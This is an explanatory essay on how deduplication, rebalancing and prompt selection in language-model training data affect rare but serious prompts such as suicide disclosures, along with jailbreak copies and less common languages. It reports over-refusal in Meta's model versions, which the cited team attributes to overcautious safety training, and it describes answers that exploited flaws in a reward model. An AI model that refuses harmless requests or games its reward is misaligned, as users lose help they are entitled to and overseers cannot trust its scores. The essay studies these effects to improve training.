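Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, is a statistical rule for dividing a sample among groups. It is the best rule for estimating an average, but it can be a poor guide for training a model.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often a finished model gives bad answers. People check $n_k$ answers from each group, and the developer averages the results in proportion to traffic. If $S_k$ is the standard deviation of the results within group $k$, the variance of the estimate is approximately

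$$\sum_k \frac{f_k^2 S_k^2}{n_k} ,$$

where $f_k$ is now the group's share of the traffic. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that minimising any sum of the form $\sum a_k/n_k$ with a fixed total gives $n_k\propto\sqrt{a_k}$. Here that means $n_k\propto f_k S_k$, which is Neyman allocation.

At $\beta=1$, the harm from training has the same form, with $a_k=f_k s_k c_k$. Frequency is squared in the variance but not in the harm, so taking the square root gives sample counts proportional to $f_k$ for estimation and prompt counts proportional to $\sqrt{f_k}$ for learning.

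Suppose the model answers 20% of disclosures badly and 2% of everything else. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.14, so Neyman allocation assigns about three of every 1,000 checks to disclosures. Three are enough for an accurate overall rate, because disclosures barely affect it, but far too few to show how the model treats suicidal people. Three disclosures per 1,000 training prompts would also be far fewer than the 122 that the harm-based rule gives.

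*TS-Neyman* (2026) uses the method for its intended purpose, estimating the average loss of a fixed model. Since the standard deviations aren't known beforehand, it estimates them from the same checks and adjusts the allocation along the way. Panaganti and colleagues derive a separate square-root rule for how many answers the model should attempt per prompt, which reduces the variance of each training update. This rule only covers prompts already in the batch, so the developer still has to choose which prompts to include.

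Even for estimation, the exponent depends on which measure of error one minimises. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) divides human responses among survey questions. Each question's sample size is proportional to the square root of its estimated difficulty when minimising squared errors, and to the cube root when minimising absolute errors. The paper recommends the cube root when difficulty estimates are unreliable, because it is less sensitive to extreme values.

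### Who sets the stakes

The stakes of 100 in the invented example have no evidence behind them. One way to choose a better number is to ask how many clumsy image descriptions would be as bad as one bad reply to a disclosure. Reasonable people could answer 100 or 10,000, and some would refuse to compare the two. With $\beta=1$, the disclosures' share of the budget changes as follows:

| Stakes of a disclosure | Share of the budget |
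|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 30.5% |
| 10,000 | 58.2% |

The square root reduces how much disagreement about stakes affects the share. A hundredfold difference in stakes, from 100 to 10,000, changes the share less than fivefold. At $\beta=0.1$, the same difference would change it about ninefold, from 9.7% to 88%.

Stakes are relative, so the developer needs to set them carefully for the other groups too. A successful jailbreak could also do great harm, and the developer might give the jailbreak script stakes of 100. That would raise its share to 37% and cut the disclosures' share to 8%. Most of the script's share would be wasted on copies, so the developer also needs an estimate of $c$. A single number per group also fails to distinguish between kinds of error. Missing an emergency may lead to a death, while treating a dark joke as an emergency causes some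 embarrassment and perhaps some loss of trust.

Developers already make such choices, though they usually describe them differently. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then tried several weights for users' heart reactions. Clinicians can judge the consequences of a bad reply to a disclosure better than engineers can, but they have no special knowledge of how much harm a coding error does. Users know their own needs, but those with the most at stake may be the least likely to answer a survey. A company also has reasons to give more weight to harms that lead to lawsuits and news coverage than to less visible ones, such as poor medical answers in a language that few of its staff read. If it published its prompt groups, their frequencies and the stakes it assigned to them, outsiders could repeat the calculation with their own numbers and see how much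 the training mix would change.

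## What deduplication and rebalancing change in the trained model

The allocation rule in the last section assumes that a model gets better at a group of prompts as the developer adds more of them. Whether this is true depends on the training stage. A weight that matters early in supervised fine-tuning can have almost no effect later, and in reinforcement learning a model can train on thousands of prompts without learning anything from them.

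### Weights and copies in supervised fine-tuning

During supervised fine-tuning, the model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct token a probability $p$, and the example has a weight $w$. With the usual loss, $-w\log p$, a training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to

$$w(1-p) .$$

Suppose a disclosure of suicidal thoughts has a weight of 14. If the model gives the next correct token a probability of 0.5, the training push toward that token is 7. Once the probability reaches 0.999, the push is only 0.014. An ordinary greeting with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.98 then gives a larger push, 0.02.

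Example weights also determine which errors a model makes when it can't fit every example, but a model large enough to fit them all doesn't face that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed deep networks early in training and that the effect faded over repeated passes through the data. Group DRO often fails in large networks for the same reason.

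Fine-tuning can end before a language model fits its training data almost perfectly. In *SEA-Guard*, for example, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) made only one pass through their data when they trained language models to recognise harmful prompts. Weights should keep more of their effect in a single pass. But if a developer repeats each disclosure 14 times, the model makes 14 passes through that group, so the group with the highest weight may be the first to stop benefiting from its weight.

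At T-Tech, a domain's share of the fine-tuning data seems to have mattered little. Tsymboi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a mixture of general conversation, instruction-following tasks and function calling, in which the model operates other software. They compared it with versions fine-tuned on only one of these domains. The mixed model scored 0.787 on a Russian instruction-following test, against 0.798 for the instruction-following version, and 68.59 on English function calling, against 69.37 for the function-calling version. On T-Tech's own test of quality, it scored 66.00, against 62.18 for the general-conversation version. The team didn't try different proportions, so a more lopsided mixture might have done worse.

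Other mixtures do cause trade-offs. In preliminary experiments, Tasawong and colleagues added general safety examples to data about Southeast Asian cultures. Their classifier improved on general tests but got worse on cultural ones.

A model is most likely to memorise duplicated data when the answer repeats along with the prompt. The 30,000 image descriptions in the invented log cover different pictures, so the model trains on most of them only once. If they all open with the same sentence, it trains on that sentence 30,000 times and may start using it elsewhere. Removing duplicate prompts won't solve this if that sentence also opens the answers to unrelated prompts.

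Nie and colleagues had this kind of problem with Meta's characters, which overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", along with stock refusals. The team wrote a program to cut repetitive phrases and correct broken formatting in its fine-tuning data and reinforcement-learning prompts. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Since the team cleaned both at once, the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from fine-tuning.

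The most direct test of deduplication at this stage comes from *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report by Ant Group's Ling Team on its language models. The team started with one to two million fine-tuning examples and used other models to generate many more. The generated data, especially the code, contained many answers with similar patterns, and the team feared these would make its models overfit. It computed embeddings of the prompts and answers and removed examples with high cosine similarity. Removing the most similar 10% to 20% did not harm the models' core capabilities.

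The report gives no scores for this comparison. In such a large set, removing a random 15% might also have done no harm, so the result is better evidence that deduplication saves computation than that it improves a model. The Ling Team's data also came largely from language models, and real users' prompts may repeat in different ways.

### Repeated comparisons in reward models

A second copy of a prompt can help a reward model because people disagree about answers. Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each person picks it with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of three people will be right with a probability of

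$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784 .$$

For the same effort, the developer could collect one judgement on each of three different prompts, and each judgement would be right 70% of the time. Repeats therefore give more accurate labels but cover fewer prompts.

Nie and colleagues tested how much the cleaner labels help. Three people judged each of a set of answer pairs from user traffic, and the team trained reward models on different versions of the results. The table shows how often the models agreed with people on pairs they hadn't seen:

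| Training labels | Tested on unanimous pairs | Tested on single random judgements |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 66.84% | 59.01% |
| Only pairs on which all three people agreed | 70.86% | 59.02% |
| All three judgements, including conflicts | 70.59% | 58.94% |
| One judgement per pair, chosen at random | 70.96% | 60.18% |

The extra judgements made no visible difference to training. They mattered much more for testing, where noise in single judgements hid most of the improvement. A developer with a limited number of judgements might therefore do best to collect one for each training prompt and several for each test prompt. However, the team kept the pairs fixed and didn't test using the saved effort to judge new prompts. They asked people which answer was more engaging, and caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

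Repeated prompts from a single template can do harm by teaching a reward model to apply people's preferences on that template to other prompts. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons from the invented log, and 300 come from the image template. People prefer the longer image description 90% of the time, but on other prompts they prefer the longer answer only half the time. The longer answer then wins 620 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that used only length would predict a 62% chance of the longer answer winning on any prompt, including disclosures. If the developer cut the template to 30 comparisons, that figure would fall to 52%.

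A real reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that length matters only for image descriptions. But if the data contain few comparisons for a rare group, the model has little evidence about whether the preference applies there too. More judgements on the template won't help, because they only add evidence about what people like in image descriptions.

Repeated templates may be why T-Tech's attempt to adapt a reward model to its own traffic went wrong. Tsymboi and colleagues trained one reward model on general comparisons and another on a mixture of general and in-house comparisons, then used each to train a chat model with reinforcement learning. On T-Tech's own test, the chat model trained with the general reward model scored 70.73 with answers averaging 286 tokens, while the other scored 68.58 and averaged 362 tokens. The researchers suspect that the in-house comparisons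 taught the adapted reward model superficial habits of style. They didn't try deduplicating or capping those comparisons, so repeated templates are only one possible cause.

A model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt can't gain from recognising the prompt alone, because any bonus for the prompt applies to both answers and cancels out. Models that predict how a user will react to a single answer lack this protection. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the task, without assessing the answer. Giving the two tasks the same ratio of positive to negative examples would remove this shortcut, whereas equalising only the number of prompts would not.

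Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. The Ling Team expanded its DPO data by reusing prompts with new answers, generated with different amounts of randomness. Results were slightly worse than with the original data, and *Every FLOP Counts* recommends seeking unique prompts instead. The paper gives no scores for this experiment either. The new answers may also have differed in quality, so repetition may not explain the whole decline.

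However, a developer shouldn't discard every new prompt that resembles an old one. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with people on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. Adding October's comparisons to the training data raised agreement on them to 72.1%. If newer models write the answers, an old prompt can produce a comparison that the reward model hasn't learned to judge.

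### Share of prompts and share of learning

In reinforcement learning, a group's share of the prompts can be very different from its share of the learning. Meta and T-Tech both use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they compare. If $G$ answers receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the usual advantage of answer $i$ is

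$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} .$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward causes no update. (Many versions, including Meta's, also penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and that penalty can still change it.)

Suppose each answer simply succeeds or fails, and the model succeeds on a given prompt with probability $p$. The chance that a set of $G$ answers includes both successes and failures is

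$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G .$$

With eight answers, this is 99% for a prompt the model succeeds on half the time, 57% for one it succeeds on nine times in ten, and 8% for one it succeeds on 99 times in 100. The table applies the formula to 10,000 prompts drawn from the invented log in proportion to traffic. The success rates are also invented and, for simplicity, are the same for every prompt in a group.

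| Group (invented log) | Success rate | Prompts | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image template | 99.5% | 3,000 | 118 |
| Homework | 90% | 2,000 | 1,139 |
| Coding | 60% | 1,500 | 1,474 |
| Greetings | 99.9% | 500 | 4 |
| Jailbreak script | 98% | 200 | 30 |
| Other | 80% | 2,790 | 2,322 |
| Disclosures | 50% | 10 | 10 |

The image template accounts for 30% of the prompts but only 2% of the prompts with mixed results. Coding makes up 15% of the prompts and 29% of those with mixed results. Removing 90% of the image-template prompts would save a lot of computation and barely change what the model learns. The square-root rule would almost double the number of greetings and add about four prompts with mixed results.

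Counting mixed results measures learning only roughly, because some produce stronger updates than others. If one answer in eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, but if half fail, each failure has an advantage of −1.

Reward models rarely give several answers exactly the same score, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. If four answers score 0.80 and four score 0.81, their advantages are the same as if four had scored 0 and four had scored 1. When such small differences are just noise, thousands of easy template prompts can push the model in arbitrary directions. Removing copies of those prompts then reduces this effect as well as saving computation.

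### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning data can affect how much a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, varied the worked solutions that models learned from, rather than users' prompts. A program summarised the sequence of reasoning steps in each verified solution. It then selected two equal-sized sets from the same pool, one with varied sequences and one with similar ones. The researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on each set and gave both versions the same reinforcement learning.

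Before reinforcement learning, two versions of one model each attempted 64 mathematics prompts eight times. The version trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 prompts (54.7%) and the other on 30 (46.9%), although the first version's average success rate was slightly lower. This fits the formula, but a difference of five prompts could easily be chance.

The results after reinforcement learning are stronger. In an experiment where one model had written all the solutions, the varied sets led to higher scores than the similar ones at all three sizes tested. Averaged over ten mathematics tests, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 3.39 to 6.17 percentage points higher. But the similar set was deliberately narrow, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit over ordinary data. On three public collections, the relative gains over random selection and four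 other methods ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%.

Zhang and colleagues controlled the amount of data and the training method, so their results are good evidence that repetitive solutions can limit later learning. But selecting solutions may also have changed which problems each set covered. It is unclear whether varied user prompts would have the same benefit, especially prompts whose answers a program can't check.

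Adding more prompts doesn't necessarily help. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts to an original set of one million. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 overall with or without the added prompts. On about 90% of the added prompts, a reward model preferred the model's answers to reference answers. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had been preferred only because they exploited flaws in the reward model.

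Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the added prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects. In a larger model of about 150 billion parameters, combining these with the original million prompts raised the overall score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. In the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. These results suggest that selecting from the new prompts works better than adding them all, but they don't isolate the effect of deduplication, because the selection was based on scores rather than similarity. Training on a random tenth for comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from adding fewer prompts.

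At Meta, choosing prompts by low average scores selected four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. Nie and colleagues prefer to choose prompts whose answers have widely varying scores. This method suits GRPO, but a wide spread can also mean that the reward model gives erratic scores on some kinds of prompts. The researchers don't report testing this method on users.

Researchers tested whether it matters when prompts were collected. Starting with the same model, they trained one version on prompts from the latest model's traffic and another on prompts from earlier models' traffic. In a live comparison, the version trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (how much active users do) and 1.6% more breadth (how regularly people use the service). The recent conversations contained both newer user messages and replies from the latest model, so it is unclear which helped.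 Still, a pipeline that keeps the earliest copy of every repeated conversation could be keeping the less useful one.

Version 12 of Meta's model overfitted to user traffic and failed to increase engagement, even though it was trained on the latest traffic. Meta responded by setting a limit that its reward models should score a new version's answers higher than the last version's no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the team also changed its annotation guidelines and mix of data to reduce the emojis that had spread in versions 11 and 12, so it's unclear which change led to the recovery.

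Prompts can also influence a model's style independently of the reward. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text given to their reward model, so it couldn't reward them directly. The chat model's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Answers with emojis may also have had a warmer tone that the reward model scored higher even with the emojis removed. If the team is right, a template that fills a prompt set with one style of conversation can spread that style even when the reward model doesn't favor it.

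### Gains in one domain and losses in another

T-Tech's experiments with reinforcement learning cast doubt on the allocation rule's assumption that groups neither help nor harm one another. Tsymboi and colleagues made three copies of their fine-tuned model and trained each on a different domain, with a different reward. Their results included the following:

| Domain trained | T-Tech's own test | Instruction following | Function calling in Russian |
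|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 66.00 | 0.787 | 58.18 |
| General conversation | 70.73 | 0.773 | 55.59 |
| Instruction following | 64.34 | 0.827 | 59.78 |
| Function calling | 62.69 | 0.784 | 66.73 |

Each copy improved most in the domain it was trained on. The copies trained on instruction following and function calling became worse at T-Tech's requests, and training on general conversation made the model worse at function calling in Russian.

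Training on several domains together also made the model worse at some of them. In an 8-billion-parameter model, training on instruction following and function calling raised the instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding general conversation restored the function-calling score but cut the instruction-following score to 0.687. The team eventually trained a separate model for each domain and merged the models' parameters. Each domain had its own reward, so the drops in score could come from the rewards as well as the mix of prompts.

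T-Tech also released a model trained by the same method without internal data. Tsymboi and colleagues report that it scores close to the deployed version on public benchmarks, and conclude that the gains came from the method rather than from proprietary data. That conclusion is reasonable for public benchmarks, but these don't measure how well a model handles the company's own templates, where internal prompts would be most likely to help.

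None of Meta's or T-Tech's training experiments isolates the effect of deduplication or rebalancing. They compare different rewards, domains or periods, and T-Tech compares its samplers by the prompts they select, not by the models trained on those prompts. A test that isolated these effects would train the same model for the same number of steps on the original log, a deduplicated version and several rebalanced versions, then report results for each group.

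### Repeated jailbreaks and over-refusal

Copies of a jailbreak can teach a model to refuse the script's wording without teaching it to recognise a harmful request. The 2,000 copies in the invented log share a 500-word script and contain 400 different 15-word requests. Suppose all the requests are harmful, each appears five times in words found nowhere else, and the developer trains the model to refuse every one.

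A very simple model might learn only which words go with refusals, strengthening a word's link to refusal by one unit each time the word appears in a refused prompt. Every word of the script would gain 2,000 units, and every word of a request would gain five. When the model next received one of these prompts, the script would contribute 1,000,000 units towards refusing and the request would contribute 75.

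Such a model would over-refuse by rejecting a harmless request inside the script, such as a question about baking bread. It might also answer one of the harmful requests if it came without the script. A language model captures far more of what words mean, so it should make these mistakes less often. But the script alone predicts every refusal in this training set, so nothing in the data corrects a model that relies on the script.

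Deduplication weakens this false lesson without removing it. If the developer keeps one copy, the script has far less influence, but it still appears only with a refusal. The developer also needs examples that separate the script from the harm, such as harmless requests inside the script paired with helpful answers, and the harmful requests in plain wording paired with refusals.

Tasawong and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in the data for their safety classifier, which labels prompts and answers in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. Earlier work had found that model-written safety data often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands, so a classifier could learn to detect grammar instead of harm. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, then removed the examples it could label confidently. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000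 examples per language, and the safety classifier trained on the smaller set performed about as well.

The comparison shows that the removed examples added little to average performance, but it doesn't show that removing them made the classifier less dependent on shortcuts. The team found that inserting extra spaces into harmful prompts lowered the harm scores that current safety classifiers gave them, even though the meaning hadn't changed. SEA-Guard's scores fell less than the other models' did, but those models differed from it in much more than deduplication. SEA-Guard is a classifier, and a chat model may use different cues because it has to write an answer.

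Applying the word-counting method to the invented jailbreaks would probably remove nearly all 2,000 copies, because the script makes them easy to label. It would also remove the 400 requests inside them unless the developer had first separated those requests from the script.

Over-refusal varied widely between versions of Meta's model. Nie and colleagues found that false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) exceeded 30% on internal test conversations for versions 5 and 6 and settled at around 20% by version 15. On user traffic, they fell from over 20% to under 5%. The team attributes the increases to overcautious safety training, and its annotators flagged false refusals in every round so that the team could correct them in later versions. The team doesn't link the problem to copied jailbreaks, and neither Meta nor the SEA-Guard team compared models trained on many copies of the same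 script with models trained on few.

Reinforcement learning may fail to correct a refusal that the model learned too strongly in fine-tuning. If the model refuses the question about baking bread in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same low score and GRPO makes no reward-driven update. Even if the model has a 1% chance of answering helpfully on each attempt, only about 8% of such prompts will produce both refusals and helpful answers. The developer therefore needs to include harmless uses of the script in supervised fine-tuning, before refusal becomes almost certain.

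## Rare but serious prompts and how they are lost

A developer who trains on too many copies of a jailbreak can at least find the copies, because they show up in any count of common prompts. Other serious prompts are so rare that a pipeline can remove all of them without visibly changing any total. They include:

- crisis disclosures, in which someone writes about suicide or self-harm
- medical emergencies, such as an overdose that has already happened
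- signs of abuse or delusion, which are often indirect ("How do I stop my phone showing where I am?" may come from someone hiding from a partner)
- unusual dangerous requests, such as a question about a poison that no other user has mentioned
- ordinary needs in less common languages, such as a question in Quechua about mixing infant formula

Pipelines lose prompts in less common languages for many of the same reasons they lose emergencies. Most of those prompts aren't emergencies, but the people who write them may have few other places to ask.

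### How common serious conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of distress appeared in ChatGPT's traffic in October 2025:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

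The first column counts each user once, however many messages they send. Suppose 10,000 people each send 30 messages in a week, and 15 of them each send ten messages about suicide. Those 15 are 0.15% of the users, but their 150 messages are 0.05% of the total. The real figures for suicide also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

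Prompt sets are made of messages, so the second column matters more here. At OpenAI's rates, 100,000 messages would include about 50 with signs of suicidal thoughts and 10 with signs of psychosis or mania. The invented log has 100 disclosures, or 0.1%, which is twice OpenAI's rate for suicidal thoughts but the same order of magnitude.

News reports usually give the share of users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the October 2025 rate of 0.15%, applying it to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls such cases uncommon but gives no new rates.

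Newer figures exist for Anthropic's chatbot, but they count conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This last figure partly measures Claude's behaviour, so it isn't a rate of delusion among users. Neither company gives separate rates for medical emergencies or signs of abuse.

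### One message on its way through a pipeline

Suppose one of the 100 disclosures in the invented log reads: "Ya no puedo más. Danny can't find out. How many of mum's sleeping tablets is too many?" The Spanish means "I can't go on". A developer could lose this message at any of the following steps, each of which has a sensible purpose.

Privacy and safety filters often come first. At Meta, Nie and colleagues check traffic for identifying details before anyone annotates or trains on it. A first name might pass, but a surname or phone number probably wouldn't. They also run safety classifiers when they sample traffic. A self-harm classifier could reject this message, although the only person in danger is its author. Meta separately adds internal safety examples to its fine-tuning data, so its model still trains on the subject, but not necessarily on the way its users write about it.

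A language filter might classify the message as Spanish based on its opening and drop it from an English set, or classify it as English based on the rest and drop it from a Spanish set. Language filters removed more of WildChat than the repeated-phrase filter did.

Next, Meta scores each prompt's quality by how well the model understands and responds to it, so a message that the current model handles badly gets a low score even if the next model badly needs training on it. Meta also has its models write several answers to each prompt and keeps the best one for fine-tuning only if its score reaches a threshold, so a message with only poor answers is dropped. It might return at the reinforcement-learning stage, where Meta favours prompts with low-scoring answers.

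Developers still need quality filters, which Jin and colleagues found essential for learning from WildChat's noisy conversations, but the choice of score matters. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A developer who filtered by thumbs-ups would therefore tend to keep conversations in which a chatbot had endorsed a delusion.

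Deduplication may then merge the message with "How many sleeping tablets is too many?", which a careful carer might ask. The two share most of their important words, and the similarity score may not reflect the difference in danger, as with other prompts that differ by a word or a clause. The risk is greater if the writer sends the question as a separate message and the pipeline compares only final messages. OpenAI notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

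Signs of delusion are especially easy to lose this way. Sharma and colleagues describe one cluster in which users moved from suspicions to elaborate stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In the first message of such a conversation, the user might only ask why a colleague keeps looking at their social media posts.

If the message survives deduplication, clustering may put it in a group too small to keep or label it as noise. If it lands in a large cluster about medicines instead, a rule that favours prompts near the centre will probably exclude it, because most of that cluster is calm questions in one language.

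The last risk is chance. If disclosures make up a fraction $p$ of the prompts, a random sample of $n$ contains none with a probability of about $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one, the developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} ,$$

which is about 3,000 when $p$ is 0.1%. It is about 6,000 at OpenAI's message rate for suicidal thoughts and 30,000 at its rate for psychosis or mania. A single disclosure is also not much to learn from. For a 95% chance of at least ten, at a rate of 0.1%, the sample has to contain about 15,700 prompts.

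Small losses at each step add up. If each of the seven steps before sampling (counting the privacy and safety filters separately) keeps 80% of the disclosures it receives, only about 21 of the 100 reach sampling. If those steps together keep half the log, disclosures fall from 0.1% of the original log to 0.042% of what remains, and the developer needs a sample of about 7,100 to have the same 95% chance of seeing one. Each step's loss seems acceptable on its own, so a team that owns only one step might never notice the total.

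### What pruning has done to small groups

The most direct test of whether semantic deduplication harms some groups more than others used images. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained models to match pictures with captions on LAION-400M, a large web collection of which 375 million pairs were still available. One version used the full collection. Another used half of it, chosen with SemDeDup, which clusters embeddings and keeps one item from each group of near-duplicates. A third used half chosen with FairDeDup, the paper's own variant of SemDeDup.

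Average performance barely changed. On ImageNet, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full collection and 89.7% with either half. The researchers then tested how often each model recognised people in 52 roles, mostly occupations, and compared the results for people who looked masculine and feminine:

| Difference in recognition by apparent gender | Full collection | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
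|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over 52 roles | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |

SemDeDup made the worst gender difference 14% larger, while FairDeDup kept it slightly below the original. SemDeDup also increased the average difference between lighter and darker skin from 0.100 to 0.112, but it reduced the worst skin-tone difference and the differences by age. FairDeDup increased the average difference between middle-aged and younger people. Slyman and colleagues describe one model for each version of the collection, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

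A smaller experiment shows more directly which images disappear. The researchers took a set of photographs that already had labels for the people in them and deduplicated it ten times with different random seeds. The share of people outside the largest gender category fell from 32.92% to 31.91% with SemDeDup and to 32.29% with FairDeDup. FairDeDup avoided a little under two fifths of SemDeDup's loss for gender and almost three quarters of its loss for skin tone.

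FairDeDup changes only which duplicate is kept. The developer lists concepts that the final collection should represent, and the program tracks how similar the kept images in each cluster are to each concept. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image closest to the concept least represented so far. A developer could try the same with prompts by adding "a person thinking of suicide" to the list. In the earlier group of 40 questions about paracetamol, this would favour the message from someone who had already taken twelve tablets. But it would still delete the other 39, and would fail if the embedding placed an article about suicide prevention closer to the concept than an indirect plea for help.

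Pruning methods that choose examples by how a model learns them can do much worse. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several such methods on standard image collections. One, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which a model's confidence in the right label varied most during training. It was arguably the best method on average accuracy in two of the comparisons. But when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, it removed some classes completely. It tended to cut most heavily from the classes that were hardest for the model. Several other methods gave slightly better results for the classes with the lowest accuracy than training on the full collection did, so pruning doesn't always do this damage.

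Their remedy, DRoP, sets a quota for each class. The developer first trains a model on the full dataset, measures its error on held-back examples from each class, and gives larger quotas to the classes with more errors. The developer then fills each quota with randomly chosen examples from that class. The researchers explain the idea with two groups of numbers, centred on −1 and 1, the second twice as spread out as the first. The dividing line with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first group and 12.1% of the second. If the second group supplies twice as many training examples, the best line moves and both errors become 9.1%. This helps the worse-served group but raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

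Random choice within each group is important. In the same example, a method that deleted the most typical numbers correctly removed more from the easier group, but the dividing line hardly moved. Deleting at random in the same proportions did help the harder group. A developer who sets a generous quota for disclosures but fills it with the most central ones could lose much of the benefit.

More recent work on speech recognition shows how an average can hide a loss, although it pruned a model rather than training data. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removed layers from the part of a speech model that processes sound. After the first cut, the error rate fell slightly overall and by 2.5 percentage points for Native American speakers. It rose by 0.9 points for Black speakers, whose error rate was already the highest at 27.2%.

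None of these experiments used chat prompts, and the models classified or transcribed rather than writing replies. No one seems to have deduplicated a chat log, trained a model on the result and published a measurement of how well it answered people in crisis. The image results make it reasonable to check for such harm, but a developer can't use them to predict how large it will be.

### Labelling risk before deduplicating

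If a developer finds the serious prompts before any other step, later steps can treat them differently. Sharma and colleagues worked in this order, although to study conversations rather than select training data. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, a larger one rated the rest, and the team then clustered descriptions of what the ratings had found. The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality yielded 132 cluster descriptions. Clustering all 1.5 million conversations first would probably have scattered many of those 7,200 among other topics.

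Labelling runs into a base-rate problem, because even a small error rate on the harmless prompts produces more flags than there are serious prompts. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of true disclosures, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of everything else. In the invented log, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
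| 100 disclosures | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 other prompts | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 8.7% of the classifier's flags are right, so it flags more than ten harmless prompts for each serious one. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it would flag about 105 for each serious one. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its own measurements and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

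Rare languages have the same problem. If ten of the 100,000 prompts are in Quechua and a program wrongly labels 0.1% of the others as Quechua, the Quechua group will contain about 100 prompts in other languages.

False alarms do little harm if the developer only exempts flagged prompts from deletion, since keeping all 1,094 adds at most about 1% to the log. They matter more if the developer also gives those prompts extra weight. The allocation rule discussed earlier gave disclosures a quota of 1,220 if their stakes were 100 times those of other prompts. The flagged prompts would nearly fill that quota, but more than nine tenths of them might be song lyrics, crime fiction and students' essays. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing, for example, explains that its live classifier deliberately flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. That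 is suitable for deciding when to show a banner with sources of help, but it would be a poor way to define a training group.

People could read the flagged prompts. At a minute each, 1,094 prompts would take about 18 hours, but the flagged prompts from a log of ten million would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A second, more accurate model can reduce the number they have to read. If it kept 90% of the true disclosures and rejected 95% of the false alarms, about 86 disclosures and 50 harmless prompts would remain. It would probably do worse in practice, because it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first model.

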